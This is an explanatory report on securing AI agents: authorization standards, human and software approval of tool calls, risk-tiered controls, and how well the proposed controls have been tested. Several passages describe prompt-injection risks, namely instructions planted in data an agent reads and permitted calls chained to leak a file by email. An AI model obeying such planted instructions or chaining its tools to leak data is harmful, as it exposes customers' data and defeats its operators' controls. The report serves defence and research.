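NIST also asked the public about agent security more generally. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OAuth and existing work on workload identity instead of inventing new protocols. Its authors include employees of OpenAI and Okta. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the proposal and replaced it with a draft of its own, which is not yet a standard. Surapani and colleagues note that the work does not yet specify how to revoke an agent's authority when its task ends. Raut's proposal is an individual's draft, so a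 company that uses its field names may have to change them later.

### Approval by people and by software

If the administrator took 15 seconds to approve each of the agent's 200 queries, the approvals would take 50 minutes, long enough for her to do much of the investigation herself. She would also probably stop reading the queries, as people who approve colleagues' requests all day often do. The NIST specialists compare this to an attack in which a thief sends login prompts until the victim accepts one. Surapani and colleagues add that too many prompts lead people to choose "remember my approval", which gives the agent standing access again.

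People can miss mistakes even when they read carefully. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review software, told Fortune (2026) about an AI assistant's code that looked valid but was based on wrong assumptions about the company's systems and would have taken down the production database.

Software can check every tool call an agent makes, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Progent, a research system that Surapani and colleagues describe, compares each tool's name and arguments with written rules before the call runs. It can allow the call, refuse it or substitute an alternative. But such rules don't account for a call's purpose. An email to an approved address passes even if its text contains customer data from another task. The rules may also allow an agent to read a sensitive file and to send an email, although doing one after the other can leak the file.

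Another research system, CaMeL, addresses part of this problem by working out the steps from the user's request, so that text the agent reads later cannot change them. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that such designs give up some flexibility. Like credentials tied to one operation, they are probably a poor fit for the slow order page. They would better suit an agent that sends every customer the same delivery update.

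Surapani and colleagues recommend sorting an agent's actions by risk. The agent can make low-risk reads with a narrow token and a log, while the system that holds the data checks riskier requests. People approve payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders, and should see the exact operation, the data involved and the sources that influenced the agent's proposal. At the retailer, software would allow the statistics queries, and a person would have to approve restarting the order service.

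The person who approves an agent's request should not always be the administrator who started the task. If she approves her own agent's request to export the customer table, only one person has agreed to it. Where the retailer requires two people for an operation, it should count an agent and its user as one.

### Which proposals have been tested

Surapani and colleagues rated how well the research they reviewed supports each type of control. Their ratings include these:

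| Control | Strongest evidence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | Production use | Within one organisation |
| Sandboxes that restrict files, networks and programs | Production use | Single agents |
| Tracking how untrusted data influences an agent's actions | Tested prototypes | Single agents, up to one organisation |
| Tokens that record and narrow authority at each handover | Designs and some prototypes | Within one organisation |

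They found no working mechanism for limiting the total information an agent can gather for a task. A fixed limit, such as 20 customer records, is easy to enforce. Getting software to work out how much information a particular task justifies is still an unsolved problem, especially when an agent combines harmless facts from several systems into something sensitive.

These ratings are judgements about published work, and the review did not test the systems itself. Two authors separately rated the same 70 combinations of control and requirement and disagreed on only nine, which suggests that they applied the scale consistently. The review's proposed architecture, which combines identity, delegation, enforcement and logging, is still a design.

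Tests of complete per-call systems are limited. He and Yu tested only their own prototype of the broker described earlier. AgenTRIM narrows an agent's tools at each step, and researchers have evaluated it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with hostile text.

Surapani and colleagues say the field has no standard benchmark for how much authority an attacker can gain through a planted instruction. Existing tests mostly count how often a model obeys such instructions. An agent that obeys 1% of them but can delete the production database may be more dangerous than one that obeys 10% but can only read product descriptions. The retailer can run a small test by planting an instruction in the delivery notes of a test order, assuming the agent obeys it, and checking which systems the agent's credentials would have let it change.
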